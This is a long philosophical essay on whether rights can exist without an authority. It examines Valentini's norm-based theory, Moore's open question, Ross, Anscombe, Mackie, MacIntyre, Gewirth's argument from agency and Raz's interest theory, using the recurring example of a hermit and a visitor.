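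Valentini thinks Becky is right both times. Becky has a duty to help, because Anna needs rest and helping would be almost no burden to Becky. But Anna's need does not give her a right to the help or the standing to demand it. Demanding it politely would make no difference, since an order with "please" added is still an order. If anyone has the standing to make a demand, it is Becky, because it is Anna's turn, although Becky would be wrong to insist. Becky's right comes from the rota, which they both accepted.

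Valentini concludes from this that interests are enough to create duties but not rights. Joseph Raz's interest theory implies the opposite, since it holds that an interest weighty enough to put others under a duty is the basis of a right. A defender of that theory might say that Anna's interest is too small, and that interests in life and bodily safety do create rights. Valentini replies with the example of a drowning child whom someone could save with little sacrifice. The duty to save the child is much weightier than Becky's, but it arises in the same way, from another person's interest. The greater weight makes breaking the duty a worse wrong, but it does not explain how anybody acquires the standing to demand that others perform it.

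This is a good reply if weight is the only difference, but the hermit and Anna also demand different things. Anna wants Becky's labour, while the hermit wants the visitor to keep his hands off him. If Becky had been hitting her, Anna could have ordered her to stop without seeming to overstep. Some philosophers think the only natural rights are rights against interference. One of their arguments is that everybody can refrain from interfering without being assigned the task, whereas duties to provide food or shelter need institutions to assign them. Valentini thinks critics have answered this argument, and she aims mostly at people who also believe in natural rights to goods and services. But a right over one's own body does not have to rest on that argument. Locke's follower would say that the hermit may give the visitor orders about the hermit's arm because it belongs to the hermit.

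### How norms could create the standing to demand

Valentini admits that one case about housework cannot prove a theory of all rights. Her theory, which she calls the positive-norm view, is this:

A has a moral right to X against B in a given context only if a positive norm in that context gives A a right to X against B and is compatible with natural duties.

A positive norm exists when enough people in the context accept some "ought" as a guide to behaviour, and it is common knowledge that they do. The British norm of queueing at the supermarket is an example. Not every norm gives someone a right. In many countries people accept that they ought to tip for good service, but no waiter may demand a tip. The requirement that norms be compatible with natural duties rules out norms of slavery, since everyone has a natural duty not to enslave others. The condition is necessary, but Valentini leaves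 open whether a norm that meets it is always enough for a moral right.

Valentini argues that social acceptance makes a norm morally binding only because people have a natural duty to respect one another's permissible choices and commitments. Those who accept a norm have committed themselves to it, so respecting them includes respecting the norm. They need not have consented to it or think it the best one available. A parliamentary candidate who would prefer proportional representation can still be committed to Britain's first-past-the-post system. Commitments that people hold only because others coerced them do not count.

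Valentini also considers people who reject a norm. Mary, a housewife, believes that husbands ought not to abuse their wives but that wives should have no standing to demand that they refrain. The norms of her society give her that standing anyway. Valentini says that Mary cannot complain about this, because she is free not to use the standing, and that her husband cannot complain either, because he was never at liberty to abuse her.

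That last point creates a problem for the theory. In a wilderness without norms, the visitor was never at liberty to break the hermit's arm, so he could not complain that the hermit's demand to stop intruded on his freedom. If this is why a norm may give Mary her standing, it is hard to see why the hermit should need a norm to have his. Valentini says that people who gave themselves such standing unilaterally would violate equality, whereas people who confer it on each other do not. But believers in natural rights say that everyone has this standing equally, so nobody claims to be above anyone else.

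It is also unclear why breaking a norm should wrong the right-holder in particular. Fornaroli (2025), in *The Moral Magic Problem in Theories of Rights*, imagines a rich country, Scandia, that gives every citizen enough money at eighteen to live comfortably for life. Morality does not require this policy, yet if officials withhold the money from one citizen, most people would say that they wrong her. Fornaroli asks how a mere convention can have this effect, and argues that the citizen's interest in the money cannot explain it. His target is the interest theory, but the question arises for Valentini too. Valentini would answer that the officials fail to respect the people who are committed to the norm. That would explain a complaint by the norm's supporters, who might not include the right-holder. Mary, for example, does not support the norm that protects her, but she is the one with the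 complaint if her husband hits her.

### Explaining away the belief in natural rights

Most people feel sure that the hermit has a right even without any norms, and Valentini argues that this feeling is poor evidence. People in liberal democracies have grown up among norms that turn most natural duties into rights, so she finds it unsurprising that they "see" rights even where the norms are missing. She adds that duties are central to many moral traditions, while individual rights prior to institutions belong mainly to the Western liberal one. She also argues that we should not postulate natural rights, because natural duties already explain why murder and slavery are wrong and leave natural rights nothing to explain.

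People have also grown up among norms against violence, so if the argument from upbringing discredits the belief that the hermit has a right, it seems also to discredit the belief that beating him would be wrong where no norms exist. Valentini needs the second belief to be true. Her comparison of moral traditions offers a reason to treat the two beliefs differently, because duties are recognised much more widely than individual rights. But she warns that translating between cultures is difficult, and she quotes the historian Bernard Lewis's remark that traditional Islam has no doctrine of human rights. She also notes that he thought its duties of rulers towards subjects might come very close to them. A tradition can also recognise that one person owes something to another without having a separate word for the other's right.

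### What the hermit has left

Suppose the hermit and the visitor meet where no norms hold. On Valentini's view, the visitor has a natural duty not to break the hermit's arm, because the hermit has an interest in not having it broken. But the hermit has no right that the visitor refrain. If nobody else is around, a norm would presumably exist only if both men accepted it. So the visitor could prevent the hermit from having a right by refusing to accept any norm against beating people.

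Valentini does allow the hermit to fight back, because a duty not to harm an attacker would burden a victim too heavily. Oddly, though, on this view the hermit may injure the visitor but has no standing to demand that he stop, and may not use threats to enforce the visitor's duty. Presumably he would have no standing to demand compensation afterwards, either.

Valentini accepts the same conclusion about slaves. In a society that recognised no right against slavery, a slave would have no right to freedom that he could claim against his master. She calls this hard to swallow. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had imagined Nowheresville, where people do their duties but nobody has rights, and argued that it would be morally poorer because its inhabitants could not make claims on one another. Valentini answers that the value of a status is no evidence that people have it by nature. Citizenship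 is valuable, but nobody is a citizen before there are states. Bentham made the same point when he wrote that hunger is not bread. Valentini also asks what good an unrecognised right does someone in a prison camp. It may do none, but that does not show that the prisoner lacks the right.

The visitor's natural duty needs a ground as much as the hermit's right did. Valentini says that people's weighty interests put others under duties, and she assumes that individual human beings are equal and ultimate objects of moral concern. No authority or norm makes this assumption true. A norm could not, because on her theory norms bind people only through the natural duty to respect one another's choices. Her view therefore does not support the claim that all morality comes from society. Like Heathwood's believer in divine commands, she needs at least one moral truth that does not come from the source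 she assigns to rights. She can say that natural duties are worth postulating because they explain more than natural rights do, but she cannot object to natural rights just because no authority created them.

### Whether the result depends on the definition

Valentini accepts that her argument is no threat to natural rights if having a right means only that others have duties towards a person because of his moral status. It is a threat only if having a right includes the standing to demand. She prefers to use "right" for that standing because a right seems to be more than the benefit of somebody else's duty, but she calls the disagreement a "conceptual quibble".

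On Hohfeld's definition, which does not mention demanding, the hermit has a claim if the visitor owes him the duty not to break his arm. Valentini's 2017 paper allows that the visitor *wrongs* the hermit, but it suggests that to wrong someone could just be to break a duty grounded in that person's interests. In that sense, Becky would wrong Anna by leaving the dishes, although Anna has no right to her help. So saying that the visitor wrongs the hermit does not settle whether he owes the hermit anything in the sense that matters for rights.

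Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, would say that a person owes the hermit an action only if the hermit has the standing to demand it. For Gilbert, for one person to owe another an action just *is* for the other to have the standing to demand it. Most theorists assume instead that a duty to someone is a plain duty plus some further fact, such as that it serves that person's interests or that he can waive it. If Gilbert is right, Valentini's definition matters, because a natural duty that nobody has the standing to demand would not be owed to anyone. Frances Kamm, whom Gilbert is answering, thinks that people can have rights, and others can owe them duties, without this standing. A believer in natural rights can agree with Kamm, or can accept Gilbert's view and explain how the hermit gets the standing without a norm.

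The power to release people from duties may help with that explanation. It seems the hermit could release the visitor from a duty, even in the wilderness, by agreeing to a boxing match. Valentini's definition concerns demanding and enforcing, and she expressly leaves aside the power to release. But if the hermit can cancel the visitor's duty without any norm, he has one kind of control over it, and it would be surprising if he could not also demand that the visitor fulfil it. She could reply that his agreement changes what his interests require, and that this changes the visitor's duty.

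### Valentini's 2023 article

In *Rethinking moral claim rights*, Valentini (2023) no longer tries to settle what a claim-right is. She follows the standard usage, which treats having a claim-right and being owed a duty as the same thing, although her earlier paper distinguished them. She argues that no definition can both fit the central things people say about claim-rights and pick out a single moral position. These statements all concern power over other people's duties, such as the power to demand, enforce or waive them or to seek compensation. But some give a reason why someone should have such power, while others mean that someone has it.

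Often both readings are true. A woman's interest in her bodily safety justifies giving her the power to demand that her husband not beat her, and she also has that power. In other cases only one reading is true. Children have a right to education in the sense that their interests justify such powers, but parents, guardians or the state hold them. The owner of an ugly ornament forgotten at the back of a closet can demand that nobody steal it. Her own interest in the ornament is too slight to justify this power, but everyone's interest in a working system of property does justify it. Valentini compares the term "claim-right" to an imaginary word, "spife", that means either a spoon or a knife. She suggests that philosophers might drop the term or keep it for a loose family of related positions, though she allows that someone may prove her wrong.

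On this distinction, the hermit's interests clearly give a reason for him to have power over the visitor's duty, and that reason exists whether or not anyone recognises it. Whether he already has the power is a separate question. The 2017 paper denied that he could have it without a norm, but in a footnote to the 2023 article Valentini leaves room for powers that people hold "independently of any social facts", so that believers in natural rights can also use her scheme. Bentham would have said that only the power is a right, not the reason for having it. If Valentini is correct about how people use the word "right", they apply it to both, and in one of those senses the hermit has a right before any law or custom exists.

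## Moral facts that are not natural facts, and the doubts they raised (1903–1981)

Bentham and Valentini deny that people have natural rights, but each accepts at least one duty that no law or custom created. Moral naturalists think such a duty is a natural fact, of the kind that observation and science can study. The English philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) argued against them in *Principia Ethica* (1903), and most later disputes about whether there are moral facts start from that book.

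### Moore's open question

Moore begins with the word "good". Shackel (2021) reads him as considering three possibilities: good is something complex that a definition could break into parts, good is something simple, or the word means nothing. Moore argues that good is simple by ruling out the other two.

Suppose someone defines "good" as "what we desire to desire", and then asks whether what we desire to desire is good. If the definition is correct, this is the same as asking whether what we desire to desire is what we desire to desire, and nobody who understands the words could doubt the answer. But people can seriously doubt whether what they desire to desire is good. So the two expressions differ in meaning, and the definition fails. Moore thinks every other definition of "good" fails in the same way, including "pleasant" and "more evolved". He also denies that "good" is meaningless,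 because people who ask whether pleasure is good can tell that they are not asking whether pleasure is pleasant. He concludes that good is a simple, indefinable property, and not a natural one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of this argument against Bentham. If "right" means "productive of the greatest happiness", then Bentham's principle is only the claim that acts that produce the greatest happiness produce it. The argument also works against anyone who says that "a right" *means* a claim that society recognises. Abolitionists who asked whether slaves had a right to be free were not asking whether their society recognised one. Darby can still hold that all rights depend on recognition, but he has to defend this as a theory about rights rather than a definition of the word.

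One objection, called the paradox of analysis in the encyclopedia, is that a successful definition will always look uninformative because it only repeats what the word already meant. Yet people can work hard to find a correct definition and still doubt it when they hear it. If so, people's doubts about a definition of "good" do not prove it wrong.

The standard reply to Moore is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still pick out the same thing. Someone who understands the word "water" but has never studied chemistry can seriously wonder whether water is H2O. The question is open to her, even though chemists have discovered by experiment that water is H2O. Likewise, "good" or "a right" might differ in meaning from every scientific expression and still pick out something natural. Moore's argument then shows only that naturalists cannot establish their view by defining words.

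This reply leaves naturalism possible but gives no reason to think it true. People could identify water as the liquid in rivers and rain before anyone knew its composition, so chemists knew what to analyse. It is less clear how a naturalist should pick out rights before investigating them. If she says a right is whatever gives others a duty to its holder, she has picked it out in moral terms, and no obvious experiment would show which natural fact fits that description. *Ethics and Theism* (2025) rejects the naturalism of the American philosopher Peter Railton and argues that some moral truths are necessary and knowable without observation, but not true by definition.

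### Ross's promise

Moore thought the right act is the one that produces the most good, so on his view the visitor owes nothing to the hermit in particular. W. D. Ross shared Moore's belief in non-natural moral facts but rejected this account of duty in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He objected that it treats other people only as possible beneficiaries of our actions, when they may also be people we have made promises to or owe debts to.

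If a man has promised to drive a friend to the airport, Ross says he has a prima facie duty to do so. Heathwood explains that Ross means a real moral reason that other moral reasons can outweigh, although the phrase suggests a duty that merely appears to exist. The man's "duty proper" is what he must do in the end. He has a duty proper to drive his friend if no conflicting prima facie duty is at least as weighty. Suppose that on the way he finds an injured cyclist whom nobody else can help. He ought to stop, even if his friend misses the flight. But the promise still gives him a moral reason, so he owes his friend an explanation and perhaps the cost of a new ticket. Brink would call the friend's claim a contributory right.

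Ross thinks the principle behind this duty has no further ground. He says the moral order these principles express is "just as much part of the fundamental nature of the universe" as the structure of space or number in the axioms of geometry or arithmetic. Geometry was a poor comparison by 1930, because Einstein's theory of gravity implied that a non-Euclidean geometry fits physical space better than Euclid's. Arithmetic is a safer comparison, since nothing similar has happened to it.

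Ross also lists a prima facie duty not to injure others, which applies to the visitor. A promise is made to somebody, so it is clear who can complain if it is broken, but a principle that merely forbids injuries leaves open whether the duty is owed to the person who would be injured. Ross could revise the principle so that if an act would injure someone, the agent thereby owes it to that person not to do it. The fact that the beating would injure the hermit would then ground his right, but nothing would ground the principle connecting injury with the right.

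### Macdonald and rights as decisions

Margaret Macdonald, a British philosopher, had studied with Susan Stebbing, Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein, according to the Aristotelian Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015). In her 1947 paper "Natural Rights", she asked what sort of statement people make when they say that everyone has a natural right to freedom. The statement is not true by definition, since someone can deny it without contradiction, and it is not a report of an observation either. Defenders of natural rights often point out that all human beings can reason, but this fact about people does not settle how to treat them.

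Macdonald concluded that assertions of natural rights resemble decisions more than statements of fact. Someone who says that all human beings are of equal worth is taking a side. She did not think this made such assertions arbitrary. People can give reasons for them, somewhat as a critic defends a judgement about a novel by pointing to its features, but these reasons never amount to proof.

Her view is close to what philosophers now call expressivism, on which moral sentences express attitudes or commitments instead of describing facts. An expressivist can sincerely say that the hermit has a right not to be beaten, and in saying so she expresses her opposition to the beating. To capture that the duty is owed to him, she can also express support for his resenting the beating, demanding that it stop and seeking compensation. She can even say that he would have the right if everybody, including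 herself, thought otherwise. She is then expressing her present opposition to beating people in a world where everyone approves of it. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn uses the term quasi-realism for this attempt to recover realist-sounding talk.

So an expressivist can agree that rights do not depend on governments or gods. In agreeing, she makes a moral commitment not to let an authority's approval excuse a beating. If someone asks what makes it true that the hermit has the right, she will say something like "it would hurt him", which is her objection to the beating. She does not think there is a further question about what the right consists in.

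The main difficulty for expressivists is a logical one called the Frege–Geach problem. Consider the sentence "If the hermit has a right not to be beaten, the visitor owes him compensation." Someone can accept this without opposing the beating. Yet together with "The hermit has a right not to be beaten", it entails that the visitor owes him compensation. Irwin (2023), in *The Philosophy and History of the Moral 'Ought'*, explains that this is awkward because the conclusion of a valid argument is true if the premises are, so the premises have to be capable of being true. Expressivists have offered several solutions, but none has won general agreement.

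### Anscombe on obligation without a lawgiver

G. E. M. Anscombe (1919–2001), a British philosopher and a Catholic, thought that talk of moral obligation had lost its sense. *Modern Moral Philosophy* (Anscombe, 1958) begins with an ordinary use of "ought". A machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. But when people say that someone *morally* ought to do something, they seem to pronounce a verdict, like a guilty verdict in court. Anscombe thought the word acquired this force during the centuries when Christians understood morality as God's law. People who no longer believe in the lawgiver have kept the word and the solemn feeling that goes with it. She compared them to people who still call things "criminal" after criminal law and courts have been abolished and forgotten.

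Anscombe considers several ways of keeping a moral law without God. She rejects the norms of a society because they can be terrible. She thinks that legislating for oneself, an idea she finds in Kant, is absurd because a legislator needs superior power. If people took nature as their lawgiver, they might decide to eat the weak. A contract does not bind people who had no idea they were making one. The human virtues might be a norm for our species in the way that a full set of teeth is. She has no objection to this, but she says that such a norm is no longer a law, so anyone who adopts it should stop talking about moral obligation.

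Her criticism still leaves room for rights, because she keeps the words "owes" and "unjust". If I order potatoes and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, in normal circumstances I owe him money. She regards this as a fact, but one that makes sense only against a background of institutions. Some injustices depend less on circumstances. She says it is always unjust to have a court punish a man for something he clearly did not do. She could presumably say that the visitor who beats the hermit for fun does him an injustice, without adding that the visitor had a moral obligation not to beat him.

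But she admits that philosophers still have to explain why an unjust man is a bad one. In *Anscombe on 'Ought'*, Pigden doubts that any such explanation would give everybody a reason to be just. A man whose lawnmower needs oil has no need to oil it if he is happy to let the grass grow. Similarly, a visitor who does not care about justice might agree that the beating is unjust and carry on.

Pigden also disputes Anscombe's history. Cudworth, Clarke and Price were believing Christians, and they distinguished what is obligatory from what God commands. If "ought" had partly meant "God commands", they would have been making a crude mistake about a common English word, and their readers would have noticed. Anscombe could reply that the word got its force from divine law and later became independent of it. But Pigden argues that if the word was already independent while people still believed in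 divine law, it could survive the loss of that belief.

Irwin thinks she contradicts herself by holding that for believers the concept included being required by divine law, that for her contemporaries it has only psychological force, and that the same concept has survived. He also points out that if "you ought to" means "a divine law requires you to", an atheist should regard moral judgements as false, not meaningless.

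The most recent full reply to Anscombe is Jeffery Jay Lowder's *Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?* (2025), in James Sterba's collection *Is an Ethics without God Possible?* Lowder raises eight objections, which challenge whether Anscombe's argument is intelligible and consistent and whether its claims are probable. He also argues that her own remedy has the defects she finds in secular ethics, and concludes that moral obligation makes sense without God.

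The journal also published its reviewers' comments on Lowder's draft, which quote his example of Wielenberg being able to save a baby from torture by lifting a finger. Like almost anyone, Wielenberg would feel an overwhelming demand to do it, and overwhelming guilt if he did not. Lowder counted the guilt as a sanction, so that an obligation can carry a penalty without a divine judge. A reviewer objected that feeling guilty is not a penalty. Even if it is, the example is a weak objection to Anscombe, who never denied that "ought" has a strong psychological effect on people. Guilt also seems to presuppose that one has broken an obligation, so it cannot create that obligation. Pigden's historical objection is more damaging, because it challenges her reason for thinking that the word ever needed a lawgiver.

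### Mackie's argument from queerness

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie (1917–1981) held that moral judgements are meaningful but false. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he agreed with Moore and Ross that people who make moral judgements mean to state objective facts. But he thought there are no such facts, so ordinary moral thought rests on a mistake. This view, called error theory, implies that the hermit has no natural right and the visitor has no natural duty.

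Mackie's best-known argument is that objective values would be too queer, meaning too strange, to believe in. They would be unlike anything else in the universe, and people would need "a special sort of intuition" to know about them (quoted in Wielenberg 2014, *Can moral laws exist without God?*). Strangeness alone is weak evidence, because numbers are also unlike physical objects, and most people still accept arithmetic. Mackie expected realists to look for such comparisons, and hoped to account for numbers and similar cases in ways an empiricist could accept.

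Moral facts would also have a built-in authority over what people do. Mackie compares them to Plato's Form of the Good, since anyone who knew the Form would know what to do and be moved to do it. A realist can give up the claim that knowing a moral fact moves people to act. The visitor might know that the hermit has a right and not care. But the right would still give the visitor a reason not to beat the hermit, even if he enjoys beating people and will never be caught. Mackie finds it hard to see how any fact could do that. Yet evidence seems to have a similar authority. A man has reason to believe what the evidence shows about his health, however much he would prefer not to. Anyone who accepts this cannot reject moral facts merely because they would give people reasons regardless of what they want.

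The remaining part of the argument concerns the link between moral and natural facts. People say that an act is wrong because it is cruel. Mackie notes that "cruel" (in the sense of causing pain just for fun) does not logically entail "wrong", yet wrongness is not supposed to accompany cruelty by coincidence. He asks what "in the world is signified by this 'because'". This is the question of grounding again, and supervenience alone does not answer it. Wielenberg answers that the "because" signifies a necessary connection, which in some cases has no further explanation. Believers in rights must connect the cruelty of the beating not only to its wrongness but also to a duty owed to the hermit.

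Mackie was an atheist, but he thought a god might help explain such moral features. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), he wrote that they would be "so odd a cluster of qualities and relations" that they would probably not have arisen unless an all-powerful God had created them. Ross would say that his principles, like the truths of arithmetic, never arose.

Mackie defended rights despite his doubts about moral facts. In a 1978 article, "Can There Be a Right-Based Moral Theory?", he proposed a morality whose basic element is each person's right to choose, progressively, how to live. He preferred this to utilitarianism, which can justify sacrificing one person's well-being to increase the total. His positions were consistent because he regarded the right as something people adopt rather than discover, much as a legislator can propose a law without believing that it already exists.

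People who adopt Mackie's morality can apply it to everyone, including hermits in the wilderness and slaves whose society gave them no rights. Mackie therefore avoids the conclusion that slaves have a claim only if the people around them recognise it. But if a slaveholder has adopted a different morality, Mackie cannot say that the slaveholder has overlooked a fact about the slave.

### MacIntyre's witches and unicorns

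In *After Virtue* (1981), the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed Anscombe's charge that modern moral language has lost its sense and, like her, recommended a return to Aristotle. He accepted that laws and customs create rights, but said that human beings have none simply as human beings, and that belief in such rights "is one with belief in witches and in unicorns".

His argument is that every attempt to give good reasons for believing in such rights has failed. He adds that no ancient or medieval language had an expression for "a right" until about 1400. Some historians date the idea earlier, and MacIntyre concedes that the lack of an expression would not show that there were no rights, only that nobody could have known of them. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had pointed out that a claim may be true even if nobody can demonstrate it. MacIntyre agrees, but replies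 that people could defend belief in unicorns in the same way.

The comparison with unicorns and witches is less apt than it looks. If there were unicorns, someone would probably have found bones or a live animal by now, so the failure to find any is good evidence that there are none. People once blamed witches for illnesses and failed harvests, but these have better explanations. Few believers in natural rights think that rights leave physical remains or cause events like these, so the lack of such evidence does not count against natural rights.

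MacIntyre's case therefore depends on his claim that all the arguments for rights have failed. Ross would not be troubled by the lack of a proof for his principles, because he thought they were self-evident and needed none. MacIntyre dismisses appeals to self-evidence and intuition in a few lines, and someone who finds it obvious that the visitor wrongs the hermit may be more confident of that than of MacIntyre's objections to intuition. He gives more attention to the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who had tried in 1978 to derive rights from what every agent needs in order to act. MacIntyre thought Gewirth moved from needing something to having a right to it without justifying the step.

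## Deriving rights from human agency, interests and nature (from 1978)

MacIntyre's objection to Gewirth, that needing something does not give anyone a right to it, can also be used to test other theories. Philosophers who explain rights without an authority often start from facts that hardly anyone disputes, for example that human beings act for purposes, can be hurt, and belong to a species with its own way of living. Since none of these facts is about rights, these philosophers need a further argument to get from the facts to a right.

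### Gewirth's argument from action

Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), who taught at the University of Chicago, wanted a foundation for morality that every rational agent would have to accept, whatever the agent's culture or preferences. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he looked for it in what people commit themselves to simply by acting. The reasoning is in the first person. Adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, it goes like this:

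1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I regard them as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my having them.
6. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
7. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
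8. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Step 2 uses "good" in a non-moral sense, since even a burglar thinks his burglary is worth carrying out. Gewirth uses "freedom" to mean control over one's behaviour through one's own unforced choices. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health and physical integrity, so it covers the hermit's arm. The next level covers whatever keeps a person's abilities from shrinking, such as not being robbed or lied to, and the highest covers what expands them, such as education. When rights conflict, the right people need more in order to act takes priority. A traveller who would otherwise freeze to death may therefore break into the hermit's hut.

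A right first appears at step 6. Gewirth calls it prudential, not yet moral, because the agent bases it on his own purposes and not on anyone else's interests. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth argues for this right by contradiction. If I deny that I have a right to freedom and well-being, I must also deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, and accept that other people may take them away. But then it is permissible for me not to have them, which contradicts step 4.

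The difficulty is that "must" and "may" can refer to different standards. A chess player who wants to win can think that she must keep her queen and that her opponent may capture it. She does not contradict herself, because "must" refers to what her aim requires and "may" refers to what her opponent is allowed to do. Gewirth insists that both words in his argument refer to the same standard, which is what the agent needs in order to act. This restores the contradiction but weakens step 5, because "The visitor ought not to break my arm" would now mean only that the hermit's purposes require the visitor not to break it. The visitor can agree with that and still break the arm, because he has not conceded that he owes the hermit anything.

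### MacIntyre's cheque and Golding's amoralist

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre did not dispute Gewirth's claim that agents need freedom and well-being, but he objected to inferring a right to them from that need. He argued that if I have a right to something, others ought not to interfere with my having it, whether or not it is good for me, and that nothing like this follows from my needing it. Anyone who claims a right because he has a certain characteristic must also grant that right to everyone who shares the characteristic, whereas saying that he needs something commits him to nothing about other people.

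He added that claims to rights make sense only in societies with certain established rules, which many societies have lacked. Claiming a right without such rules would be like presenting a cheque for payment in a society that did not use money.

Gewirth answered MacIntyre in *Rights and Virtues* (1984) and again in a two-page note, *A Brief Rejoinder* (1985). In the note, he holds that the claims rest on the needs of action, so they belong to anyone who wants to achieve a purpose, not just to members of modern, individualistic societies. Elsewhere he points out that slaves claimed rights against their masters, and black South Africans against the defenders of apartheid, although no accepted rule or agreement gave them those rights. This is a fair answer to MacIntyre's cheque analogy, because people can evidently understand a claim that the rules around them reject. But MacIntyre could reply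 that these people had learned the idea of a right from societies that already used it.

It does not answer the objection about needs. White (2020), in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, says that MacIntyre rejected a position Gewirth did not hold. Gewirth indeed argued only that a person who has a need cannot, from their own point of view, avoid claiming a right, not that the need amounts to a right when seen from outside. But the example of the chess player shows that this claim can be doubted too.

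The legal philosopher Martin Golding raised a different objection. He imagined an amoralist who looks after himself and never uses the word "right". This person neither claims rights nor denies having them, so he never makes the denial that is supposed to lead him into contradiction. Gewirth had already replied to this objection in his book, arguing that even an amoralist has to use some "oughts". If the amoralist will die unless he runs, he must think that he ought to run. Then he must think that he ought to be free to run, and hence that other people ought not to stop him. Here too a requirement on the agent turns into a requirement on everybody else, and the amoralist could stop before that step by thinking that he has to get away but that others have no reason to let him.

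### From my right to everyone's

If the hermit does have a prudential right, he must accept that the visitor has one too, since both are agents. Adina Schwartz, who reviewed *Reason and Morality* in 1979, thought the hermit has to admit only that the visitor has equally good prudential reasons to claim rights for himself, and that he can consistently refuse to grant the visitor those rights. E. J. Bond accepted much of the argument but said that a prudential right is still only prudential even if everyone has it.

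Christoph Bambauer answers both critics in *Rights-Based Ethics* (2026), a collection edited by Düwell, Keyserlingk and Richter. He thinks prudential rights are claims that no agent can consistently give up, and that Schwartz mistakes them for ordinary selfish interests. Someone who makes such a claim on the ground that they are an agent is inconsistent if they ignore the same claim in another agent. Bambauer takes Bond's objection more seriously and concedes that Gewirth cannot strictly rule out other conceptions of morality.

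Deryck Beyleveld, a professor of law and bioethics at Durham, has defended Gewirth at greatest length. He asks us to imagine an agent, Agnes, who says that she has her rights because she is clever, and not just because she is an agent. This implies that she would have no rights if she became stupid. But she would still need freedom and well-being, so by her own reasoning she would still have to claim rights to them. Being an agent is the only characteristic she can rely on in every circumstance, and Brian is an agent too. This is a good argument for moving from step 6 to step 8 if the right in step 6 already puts other people under a duty. If that right is only a demand that serves Agnes's purposes, the argument shows only that Brian has the same kind of demand.

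In his chapter for Düwell's collection, Beyleveld replies that critics wrongly treat Agnes's point of view as private. He argues that she cannot ask "What ought I to do?" unless she can imagine having views other than her own, and so can think of herself as one possible agent among others. Reasoning from Brian's position is therefore already part of reasoning from hers. Beyleveld may be right about what self-understanding involves, but a chess player also has to think from her opponent's position, and she learns what he needs without gaining a reason to provide it.

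Beyleveld accepts that Agnes may understand the principle and not care about it. He says this does not excuse her, because an imperative is by its nature something people can disobey. He is right about that, but the critics doubt whether Agnes has any reason to respect Brian's needs, whether or not she cares. Beyleveld also has a more modest argument for people who already believe that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. If they think each agent ought to protect his own capacity to act, and count Brian's needs as they count their own, they have to grant Brian rights to what he needs for action. That seems correct, but the argument relies heavily on the belief in equality, as a repaired version of Hart's argument would have to.

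Even if Gewirth's argument succeeds completely, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it strictly proves only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, not that they do have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, since people can have no better reason to respect a principle than that they cannot consistently reject it. But it does matter to what grounds rights, because the fact that people cannot consistently reject a claim may not be what makes it true. For example, no one can consistently think "I do not exist", but that inconsistency is not what makes it true that the person exists.

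### Carrier's overriding imperatives

In a 2025 article for Sterba's collection, the American historian and philosopher Richard Carrier also starts from rational agents, but he relies on what they want rather than what they must claim. A hypothetical imperative tells someone what to do given their aims, as in "oil the machine if you want it to run". Carrier argues that moral facts can only be the imperatives that override all others, and that for any rational agent some hypothetical imperatives always do. He concludes that those imperatives are the moral facts in every possible universe that contains rational agents. In his view, God might know them better than people do, and could change some of them by changing the laws of physics, but could not be their author.

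If Carrier is right, there is something that each person most ought to do whether or not God exists. But whether the visitor ought to leave the hermit alone would still depend on whether beating people would frustrate what the visitor wants most, and for some people it might not. Carrier could say that anyone who reasoned well from full information would want a peaceful life among others. Even then, the visitor's reason not to break the hermit's arm would be that doing so is bad for the visitor, and the hermit would have no more claim on him than the machine has on its owner.

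### Raz and the hermit's interests

A simpler suggestion is that the hermit has the right because a broken arm is bad for *him*. Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, gave this idea its most influential form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His definition is, in substance:

A person has a right if and only if he can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of his well-being (an interest of his) is a sufficient reason for holding that someone else has a duty.

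The hermit has a weighty interest in keeping his arm unbroken, and the visitor gives up only some fun by respecting it. That interest is therefore a sufficient reason to hold the visitor to a duty, so the hermit has a right. On this account the right comes first and the duties follow from it. Raz adds that the same right can produce new duties as circumstances change. If someone builds a road past the hut, for example, drivers acquire a duty not to run the hermit over.

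Raz's definition improves on an older one from Bentham, who thought, chiefly about legal rights, that a person has a right if he stands to benefit from somebody else's duty. Van Duffel (2013), in *Moral Philosophy*, points out that I benefit from everyone's duty not to murder my friend, but the right not to be murdered is hers. Raz can say that her interest in living is the reason for the duty, while my interest in her survival is not, or at least is not needed to justify it.

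The interest theory has more difficulty with rights that exist mainly for other people's sake. A journalist has a right not to tell the police who her sources are, but van Duffel says the reason for this right seems at least as likely to be the public's interest in a free press as the journalist's interest in doing her job. Promises raise the opposite problem. In *Could There Be Universal Natural Rights?*, Flew considers someone who promises you to do something for a third person. You acquire a right that he do it, but on Flew's view the third person, who benefits, does not. Raz can answer that you have an interest in being able to bind people by their promises. The theory then fits the case, but only by finding an interest to match a right we had already identified in some other way.

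The hermit's right not to be beaten does not have these complications, because he is both the one who would suffer and the one who would complain. His case still raises the question of what the word "reason" adds to the definition. A car has needs of a sort, and a weed in the hermit's garden does better with water, but no one has a duty to provide for either. Raz addresses this by holding that, apart from artificial persons such as companies, only those whose well-being has ultimate value can have rights, meaning that it matters in itself and not merely because it serves something else.

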